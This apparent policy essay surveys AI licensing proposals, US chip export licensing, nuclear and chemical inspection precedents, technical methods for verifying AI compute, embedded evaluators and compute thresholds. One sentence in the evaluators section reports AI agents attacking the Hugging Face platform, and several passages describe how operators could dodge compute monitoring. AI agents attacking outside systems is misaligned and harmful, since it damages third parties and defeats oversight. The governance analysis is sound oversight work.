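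The FRONTIER Act, from the House Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would license the independent organisations that assess developers, not the developers themselves, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers could work without permission, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work if the secretary finds that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). That finding requires judgement, but most developers would never need a favour from the secretary, whereas under a discretionary licence they would need one for every model.

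A stricter proposal, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would treat all developers alike, though it would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. The new body could show favouritism afterwards, when it chose whose model to review first.

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. They had also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, with companies having the right to challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety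 talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in September. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump has resisted new AI rules, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass his separate bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, before the session ends.

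### A licence without a law

The legal institute LawAI thinks a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, but that officials could use export rules to do part of what licensing would do. Its *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists those rules among the most promising existing powers. The Trump administration used export rules in June 2026.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, recounts this sequence of events. On 2 June an executive order stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of "trusted partners" at the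 government's request and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. In August the administration finished a "voluntary framework" for such models but did not publish it.

This is about as bad as a licence can be under the four rules. The first decision hit one company's models, the criteria are secret, and the policy reversed within days. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, since the model had powerful hacking abilities. But the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court, and without published criteria nobody outside the government can tell whether the action was a precaution or a reprisal. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

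### Who gains from a licence?

In September 2026, after several AI executives called for a slower pace, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler had argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that they call for regulation that will hurt their competitors. Established firms want control over who may enter their market, and politicians can supply it. Each firm gains much more from such control than any one customer loses, so firms lobby harder than customers do.

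Stigler tested the idea on American weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned more of them, and where lorries threatened railways less because the railways carried goods over longer distances. Road quality also mattered. A weight limit can thus protect both roads and railways, and readers can't tell from its wording how much it serves each purpose.

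Licences suit this strategy well because delay alone can be costly. If approval takes six months, a start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing to sell loses $60 million while it waits, whereas an established laboratory keeps selling its previous model.

The evidence on compliance costs comes mostly from other industries. NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, spent about $500 million getting its first design approved by the regulator. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week of the EU's general privacy law taking effect in 2018. The suppliers' market became 17% more concentrated, and Google's share grew relative to its rivals'. The privacy law required no licence and applied to everyone, so a rule can help the largest firm even if no official favours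 it. Neither case shows what an AI licence would cost, since it might require little more than the tests careful developers already run.

The leading AI companies disagree about regulation, which doesn't fit a simple story of capture. If licences simply protected these companies, they would probably agree about them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 and gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a rival group that opposed the sponsor of New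 York's RAISE Act.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. The reply is fair for small companies, but it doesn't cover mid-sized rivals or a future licence with no exemption.

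Hawley makes a narrower charge. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he supports regulation but objects to executives who want both a role in writing it and an exemption from antitrust law. This complaint is more useful because a legislature can take a company's advice about the danger without letting the company write the licence conditions. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes other safeguards, such as subsidies for small applicants, a waiting period before regulators may work for the companies they regulated, and rotation of staff between posts.

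### Licences for chips

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and this regime shows how licences work when large sums and national rivalry are involved. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the system to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could expect refusals. Most others faced caps of very roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027.

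The tiers were public, but they broke the first rule by naming countries. Spain was in the top tier and Portugal in the middle one, and no published formula explained why. Exemptions and company quotas also made the rule complicated. One quota barred an approved American cloud company from placing more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Even allies already doubted American motives. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that France's AI Commission had complained that Biden's earlier AI order reinforced American dominance by slowing development abroad.

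On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the tiers and told officials not to enforce them. This broke the fourth rule. The reversal wasted the effort of companies that had planned data centres around the quotas and benefited those that had lobbied against them.

The administration then bargained with individual companies. In April it had required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the earlier limits. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the licences would be granted. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. The agreement broke the first rule because it was made for two companies, and the second because it was not public. It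 also did nothing for security, since a chip is equally useful to an army whether or not the seller pays the government a share.

The payment gave the government a motive to cheat, like the one Akbarpour and Li studied in auctioneers. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. The government would get $250 million for approving $1 billion of sales and nothing for refusing them. American law forbids fees for export licence applications, perhaps for this reason.

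A January 2026 rule put the H200 policy into general terms. Officials would consider applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule named no product, but AMD already sold a chip just under both limits, the MI325X, with a score of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, and Buterin and Weyl would call this overfitting.

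The choice of buyers became public only in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* found the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, including some with ties to blacklisted firms. A congressional committee chairman then released records showing approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of May. Tencent and Alibaba, both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, accounted for about a quarter of those chips. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

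House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions. They may find nothing improper, but if the department had published its criteria and its approvals, outsiders could have checked the approvals against the criteria months earlier. Chinese developers could also get around the restrictions by renting the restricted chips in data centres abroad, until the department moved against the practice on 16 November.

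Members of both parties now want to put stricter rules into the annual defence bill. One proposal described by Lau and colleagues, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Act fails the first rule because it names a country. But it would treat American sellers more neutrally than the current system does, because no company could negotiate an exemption.

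### When the company issues the licence

Companies also decide who may use their most powerful hacking tools. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. These included Amazon and Google, which are large investors in Anthropic. Both run software that billions of people depend on, so a fair process might well have chosen them, but outsiders have no way to check whether the process was fair.

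OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, is closer to a rule-bound licence at its lowest level, where individuals can apply by verifying their identity. Researchers need an invitation to use its most permissive tools.

Private companies have the right to choose their customers, but their choices matter more when only one or two companies have a model like Mythos, because people refused by one may not find another. If two security firms compete for the same clients and only one can use Mythos to search for flaws, the other may lose its business without learning why. AI companies could reduce suspicion of favouritism by publishing their conditions for access, for example that they admit anyone who maintains software on more than a million computers. But attackers would then know what they have to fake, so some checks would have to stay secret.

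### Partial remedies

American courts have long limited officials' discretion over licences for speech. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a minister who had marched without a permit, because the city could refuse permits on grounds as vague as public welfare. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it ruled that film censors must decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Whether such rules apply to AI models is unsettled, but *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists the First Amendment among the main litigation risks for a law that requires approval before release. The burden of proof is the hardest rule to transfer, since the point of licensing dangerous models is to make developers show that they are safe.

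Published reasons could turn some discretion into rules. An authority that refused Birch a licence because of an unlisted danger would have to describe the danger, in a sealed annex if necessary, and apply the same test to Alder and every later applicant. It could still single out the first company, but it would then have to apply that test to companies it favours.

Deadlines stop officials from blocking an application by ignoring it, but they can make decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that medicines American regulators approved just before a deadline were several times as likely as others to have serious safety problems later. The regulators disputed some of the data. If an AI regulator missed a deadline, the case could go to a judge instead of the model being approved automatically. But appeals favour companies that can afford good lawyers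 and can wait a long time. They also protect only the applicant, so a rival that suspects favouritism would need a separate right to challenge an approval.

Random allocation removes favouritism completely, but it suits few licensing decisions. In the 1980s the United States gave out many mobile-phone licences by lottery. The lotteries attracted hundreds of thousands of applications, many from speculators, and one group of winners sold its licence for Cape Cod for about $41 million. It would be absurd to decide by lottery which AI models are safe, but sensible to use one to set the order in which a busy laboratory tests them.

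Officials could also assign cases to examiners by lot, which stops companies from choosing a sympathetic examiner and lets outsiders measure how much examiners differ. In a 2007 study of American immigration courts, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another. That comparison needed many cases, but few companies train models large enough to need a licence. If one official tends to approve 90% of applications and another 50%, and each handles five a year, the stricter one will by chance approve at least as many as the other in about one year out of eight.

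## Can people who distrust the inspectors trust an inspection?

Under Buterin's second rule, outsiders should be able to check how officials carry out a rule. Inspectors of AI developers could rarely allow this fully, because their evidence includes training code, customers' data and, in military laboratories, the purpose of a model. Publishing that evidence would give rivals and thieves most of what they want, but if the inspectors keep it secret, everyone else has to trust them.

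The inspected side has its own reasons to distrust inspectors. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A Chinese official who remembers this might refuse to let an American expert into a data centre, even if a treaty promised confidentiality.

People can object to who inspects, to what triggers an inspection, or to the lack of anyone who can check the inspector. Arms-control treaties have tried to address all three, with mixed success.

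### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material in states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five other states keep theirs. Each inspected state declares its material, and inspectors check the declaration by bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. It should have 120 kg left, so if inspectors find 118 kg, 2 kg is missing. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

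The bookkeeping meets Buterin's rules fairly well. The same eight-kilogram figure applies to Sweden and Iran, and a state that suspects bias can compare its own inspections with the published quantities. The public can check much less, because the Agency gives its detailed annual report to governments and publishes only a summary.

The method's efficacy is limited in two ways. First, if a large plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Second, bookkeeping covers only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the site where the IAEA had regularly checked its declared material.

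Inspectors of AI would face both problems. The EU allows developers' compute estimates to be off by up to 30%, far more than 1%. Even a perfect audit of a declared data centre would not detect an undeclared one.

### Equal rules or equal suspicion?

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA began to look at each state as a whole. It considers how that state might obtain material for a bomb, including in secret, and concentrates inspections on the most likely routes. The Agency calls this the State-level concept. Under it, two countries with identical reactors can receive different numbers of inspections.

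Under uniform treatment, much of the inspection effort had gone to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan, Canada and Germany. Suppose inspectors have 100 days to divide between one state with 20 ordinary reactors and another with a single reactor and a record of suspicious imports. If they divide the days by reactor, the first state gets 95 days and the second gets 5. Anyone can check that division, but it's a poor way to find a secret weapons program because it gives so little time to the more suspicious state.

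Russia led the objections to the new approach from about 2012. Its diplomats argued that the Agency would be making political judgements and relying on intelligence from hostile governments. In its fullest defence, in August 2014, the Agency's secretariat said the approach gave inspectors no new legal powers and covered every state with a safeguards agreement, and that differences in how it was applied to them would follow from six objective factors. Some of these are easy to check, such as the type of agreement and the size of the nuclear industry. But two officials could easily disagree about another factor, the nature and scope of a state's cooperation with the Agency. Member states welcomed the clarifications that September, though Russia kept its doubts.

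A uniform method is more credibly neutral, but it wastes inspections and misses secret programmes. The targeted method is probably better at finding cheats, but it requires someone to judge several factors without set weights, which the EU's criteria for risky models also leave to officials.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a compromise for ordinary chemical plants. Its inspectors must select many of them at random, with weights that take into account fair geographical spread, among other factors. Weighting can make riskier sites more likely to be picked without letting an official choose a particular one. An AI inspectorate could give ten lottery tickets to a data centre with 100,000 chips and one ticket to a data centre with 10,000, and publish the list of tickets before the draw.

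States also influence who inspects them. The IAEA needs a state's approval for each inspector, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew approval for several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors. A veto protects states from spies, but a state can also use it to exclude the inspectors most likely to find violations. Limiting how many inspectors a state can veto each year would leave some protection against spies and make it harder to exclude every expert.

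### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse. The treaty organisation's 41-member executive council can stop an abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and can then delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours, while inspectors watch the exits.

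The treaty protects secrets through "managed access". The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and let inspectors pick a sample of rooms to enter instead of opening them all. It must then make a reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden parts contain nothing illegal.

In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member used its power to demand an inspection of another member, even though members accused one another of keeping chemical weapons. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence sources, will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a retaliatory demand. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell from the lack of demands whether it did.

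*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI treaties, six of which include challenge inspections. The record on chemical weapons suggests that a treaty should not depend on a rival having the courage to request an inspection. If a lottery or a published trigger, such as a data centre's unexplained use of electricity, started inspections instead, no government would have to make an accusation.

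However, automatic triggers need to be very accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 large computing jobs are illegal training runs, and the software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 9 or 10 illegal jobs and about 50 legal ones, so about five out of six inspections would target innocent parties. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to fool it.

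The 108-hour delay would also do more damage to an AI inspection than to a chemical one. Nerve agents leave traces on walls and in soil, but a developer can delete the records of a training run in minutes. Inspectors would need records that the developer made earlier and cannot alter, and most technical proposals for AI try to provide such records.

### Finding the chips

The simplest proposal is a register that lists every advanced AI chip and its owner. It would be feasible because few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, and that only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. A register records who took delivery, but it relies on what the manufacturers and later owners report. Ansari considers it a near-term option that requires engineering but no fundamental research.

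A location check tests whether a chip is still where its owner claims. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away and so cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has been moved, because the network may have been busy.

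The check depends on the key still being inside the chip and on whoever runs the servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the US government certify an independent third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET judges the method affordable and expects it to give physical inspectors leads, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

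Congress may soon require location checks on chips. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which neither chamber had yet passed in final form. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, had called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Legislators may therefore have to rely on a manufacturer's own word about whether a check on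 it will work.

The March 2026 version of the bill also let the Commerce Department accept "periodic on-site audits" instead of electronic checks. The blogger Laiba Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler who knew the timetable could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use unannounced visits to prevent this kind of preparation.

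### Proving what the chips did

A chip's location doesn't reveal what it computes. One remedy is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the program it is running, using a key its maker built in. The owner could also have the chips save a snapshot of the model every hour and publish a hash of each snapshot, which would expose any later change to it.

Attestation can convince anyone who trusts the chip's maker, which for most large developers means trusting an American company. Similar features in Intel's processors have repeatedly had flaws. Nvidia's H100 can already attest to work on a single chip, but Ansari found in April 2026 that the technology did not yet cover jobs that run across many chips, as large training runs do. Counters built into new chips to record every operation would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another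 4 years before enough data centres had the new chips.

Devices outside the chips could avoid some of this wait. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without any processor that both sides have to trust. Somebody would still have to check whether the record matches what the developer declared.

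Researchers on nuclear disarmament have faced the same problem with devices that confirm a warhead is real without revealing its design. The host fears that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it. Suppose the host supplies ten copies, and the inspector picks one at random to use and five others to take apart. If the host rigs one copy, the inspector has a 10% chance of using it. If the host rigs more, the inspector will probably find a rigged copy among the five, so the chance of cheating successfully never exceeds 10%. A treaty on AI could use the same procedure for monitoring devices, as long as the copies the inspector takes away contain no secrets.

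Recomputation is a more direct check on the training. A developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and publishes a hash of the model snapshot at the end of each one. The inspector picks segments at random, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next, and compares the results. If the developer has falsified 50 segments, repeating 59 segments has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it has falsified only one, the chance is about 6%.

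The inspector and the developer can choose the segments together so that neither controls the choice. Each picks a secret number from 0 to 999 and publishes a hash of it, mixed with a long random string so that the other can't guess the number. They then reveal the numbers, add them and keep the last three digits of the sum. The result is random if either chose honestly, and anyone can check the addition. Refusing to reveal a number would have to count as a failed inspection.

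Recomputation takes a lot of computing power. For a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, repeating 59 segments takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for an entire model. The inspector also needs the real training data and a computer that both sides trust. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so an honest repetition may not match exactly, and the inspector has to allow some error. Ansari rates these protocols as still requiring research and notes a proposal to run them on a neutral, jointly trusted cluster.

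With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show that it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train a model with a certain hash, without giving anyone the model or the data. Anyone with the proof could check it on an ordinary computer.

Proofs that a model was trained correctly are hard to produce. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published a system that makes such proofs for neural networks. For an image model with 10 million parameters, proving a single training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes, though checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds. A large language model has tens of thousands of times as many parameters, and training it takes a very large number of steps. Even if proving took only a thousand times as much computing as training, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 10²⁹ FLOP to prove. Proofs of what a finished model computes are easier to produce but also immature.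 *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found in September that none of the large AI providers it examined in detail offered them.

| Method | What it proves, and to whom | What people must still trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Who took delivery of each chip, to whoever keeps the register | Manufacturers' and owners' reports | Near-term |
| Location check | That a chip's key is close to a server, to whoever runs the server | That the key is still in the chip | Near-term |
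| Attested log | Which program a chip ran, to anyone who trusts its maker | The maker and the chip's resistance to tampering | Works on single chips, needs research for large clusters |
| Recomputation | That the sampled steps led to the declared model, to whoever repeats them | The computer that repeats them | Needs research |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a declared computation followed a rule, to anyone | The mathematics and the software | Needs research, far too slow for large models |

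### The chips nobody declared

All the methods for checking what a chip has computed apply only to chips that the inspector knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that these methods depend on a known owner who cooperates. An uncooperative owner could do forbidden research on secret chips and then use the results in a permitted run on monitored ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. They cite Epoch AI, which used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15%. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. That many chips could reach the EU's compute threshold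 in about a month.

Governments could find more than Epoch did because they can demand sales records. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a plan in which the United States and China move their chips to sites that each lets the other audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips, enough to fill thirty sites at the satellites' limit. The group calculates that a country that cheated would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with that many chips. That figure depends on forecasts of how quickly methods improve, which outsiders can't verify by inspection.

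Mutual audits have a precedent in the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Neither had to believe that an inspector was neutral, because each sent its own. But the arrangement was easy to end. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

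Better monitoring may not be enough to make rivals stop. In *Import AI 468*, Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, an economic model of two firms that each gain by developing a technology that may destroy them both. If neither believes that the other will respond reasonably, they race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news of what the rival is doing can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. Very fast news makes stopping stable again, so in this model a slightly better inspection system could do harm even though a much better one would help. The model is simple, however, and real governments could avoid waiting for each other by agreeing to stop at the same moment.

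### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside scrutiny of AI companies in 2026 comes from people rather than cryptography. In September Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented that July's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument holds no matter who does the evaluating.

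In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. It also explains why the public can't see everything, and lists information about compute as commercially sensitive. Compute also determines whether a developer meets the EU's and California's thresholds.

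On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of what Altman promised.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A law could protect such conversations, as whistleblower laws already protect some reports to the government.

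### Who appoints the auditor, and who pays?

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose its own evaluators and pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, while the non-profit groups it is talking to would use their own money. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accountants learned this from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. After the collapse, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

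Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a field experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that payment mattered most. Still, it suggests that outsiders should check how an auditor was hired before they read the report.

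Randomly assigning inspectors would be harder in AI because so few groups have the necessary skill. If only four do, and a company has commercial ties with two of them, the draw is between the other two.

New laws deal with parts of this problem. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol on a public register and would let people report their misconduct. A register helps establish who may audit, but it neither assigns auditors to companies nor pays them. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring audits, but an audit requirement can still let developers choose and pay their own auditors. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have required each developer to hire an auditor every year. An audit law would come closer to neutrality if the state collected a fee from every covered developer and chose the auditor by lot.

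The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest of these arrangements. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. It is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026) and to have a board committee receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and an easy test without breaking its promise.

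Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the question is a good one. In the United States, a public board has inspected the auditors of listed companies since Enron's collapse, but no equivalent board inspects AI auditors.

### What an ordinary observer could check

The public could check an inspection's procedure more easily than its findings. People could read the list of sites in an inspection lottery, check the draw, count each company's inspections and see who paid for them. If inspectors published hashes of their reports, people could later confirm that nobody had altered a report before its release. These checks require no access to secrets and would expose crude favouritism, such as nine visits to one company and one to its rival.

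Journalists could also check a complete shutdown fairly easily with thermal satellite images, because an idle data centre uses little electricity and gives off little heat. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching chips off as the fallback when inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. The public could thus verify a shutdown more easily than a limit that permits some kinds of training and forbids others, although a shutdown would also stop useful work.

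Only rival states could check most of what happens between the procedure and a shutdown, such as whether the chips in a foreign data centre match the register and whether a sampled training run is genuine. These checks require physical access, which states would not grant to the public. Only experts who have seen confidential evidence can judge a model's abilities or a company's internal safeguards.

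The public could rely on people who have seen more than it has, as it does in elections. In many countries, each party sends observers to watch the counting of votes. Most voters never see the count, but they know that people who wanted to find fraud were in the room. An AI inspection could similarly include an expert chosen by a rival company or state, who would have to keep secrets but would have the right to say publicly that the procedure was not followed. The observer might object for tactical reasons, so the inspectorate would need to publish its answer to any objection. If the observer did not object, that would be better evidence that the procedure was followed than the inspector's own assurance.

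Having rivals observe an inspection builds trust only if their interests conflict over what is being inspected. The United States and China might both prefer to hide a military project from smaller countries, and two leading companies might both accept a lax inspection that kept newcomers out. At least one observer should therefore come from a party that such a bargain would hurt, like a smaller state or a start-up.

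## Can a limit stay fixed while AI changes?

If lawmakers never change a limit on AI, it gradually stops matching the danger they had in mind. But Buterin's fourth rule is to make changes rarely, because people who revise a rule know who will gain from the revision. A legislature that sets a compute threshold therefore has to choose between letting the number become outdated and revising it repeatedly, which gives the legislature more chances to help its friends.

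### What 10²⁵ FLOP will buy

A compute threshold goes stale mainly because algorithms become more efficient, so a given amount of compute yields more capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured this growth in efficiency using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, so efficiency grew almost threefold each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or yearly growth of 5.3 to 1.8 times. The tests measured how well models predicted ordinary text, so the rate for dangerous abilities could be quite different.

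*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found faster gains in efficiency than earlier studies had, though its results were broadly consistent with theirs. It placed many tests on a single scale, which allowed comparisons between models that had never taken the same test.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. This catch-up progress may be faster than progress at the frontier, since latecomers can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where the post also appeared, called the figure an overestimate. Catch-up progress is still the relevant measure for a compute threshold, because a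 dangerous copy trained with less compute than the threshold does as much harm as the original.

Different rates have very different consequences for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The table includes 6 times a year as an illustrative rate between the estimates of 3 and 16:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP buys what first took 10²⁶ | What 10²⁵ FLOP buys after four years |
|---|---|---|
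| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | What first took 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | What first took 8.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | What first took 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months | Too uncertain to project |

The last column is 10²⁵ multiplied by the yearly gain once for each of four years, so a gain of 3 times a year gives 81 × 10²⁵. At that rate, in four years a developer could stay just below the European line and train a model as capable as one far above California's line today.

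### Should the number rise or fall?

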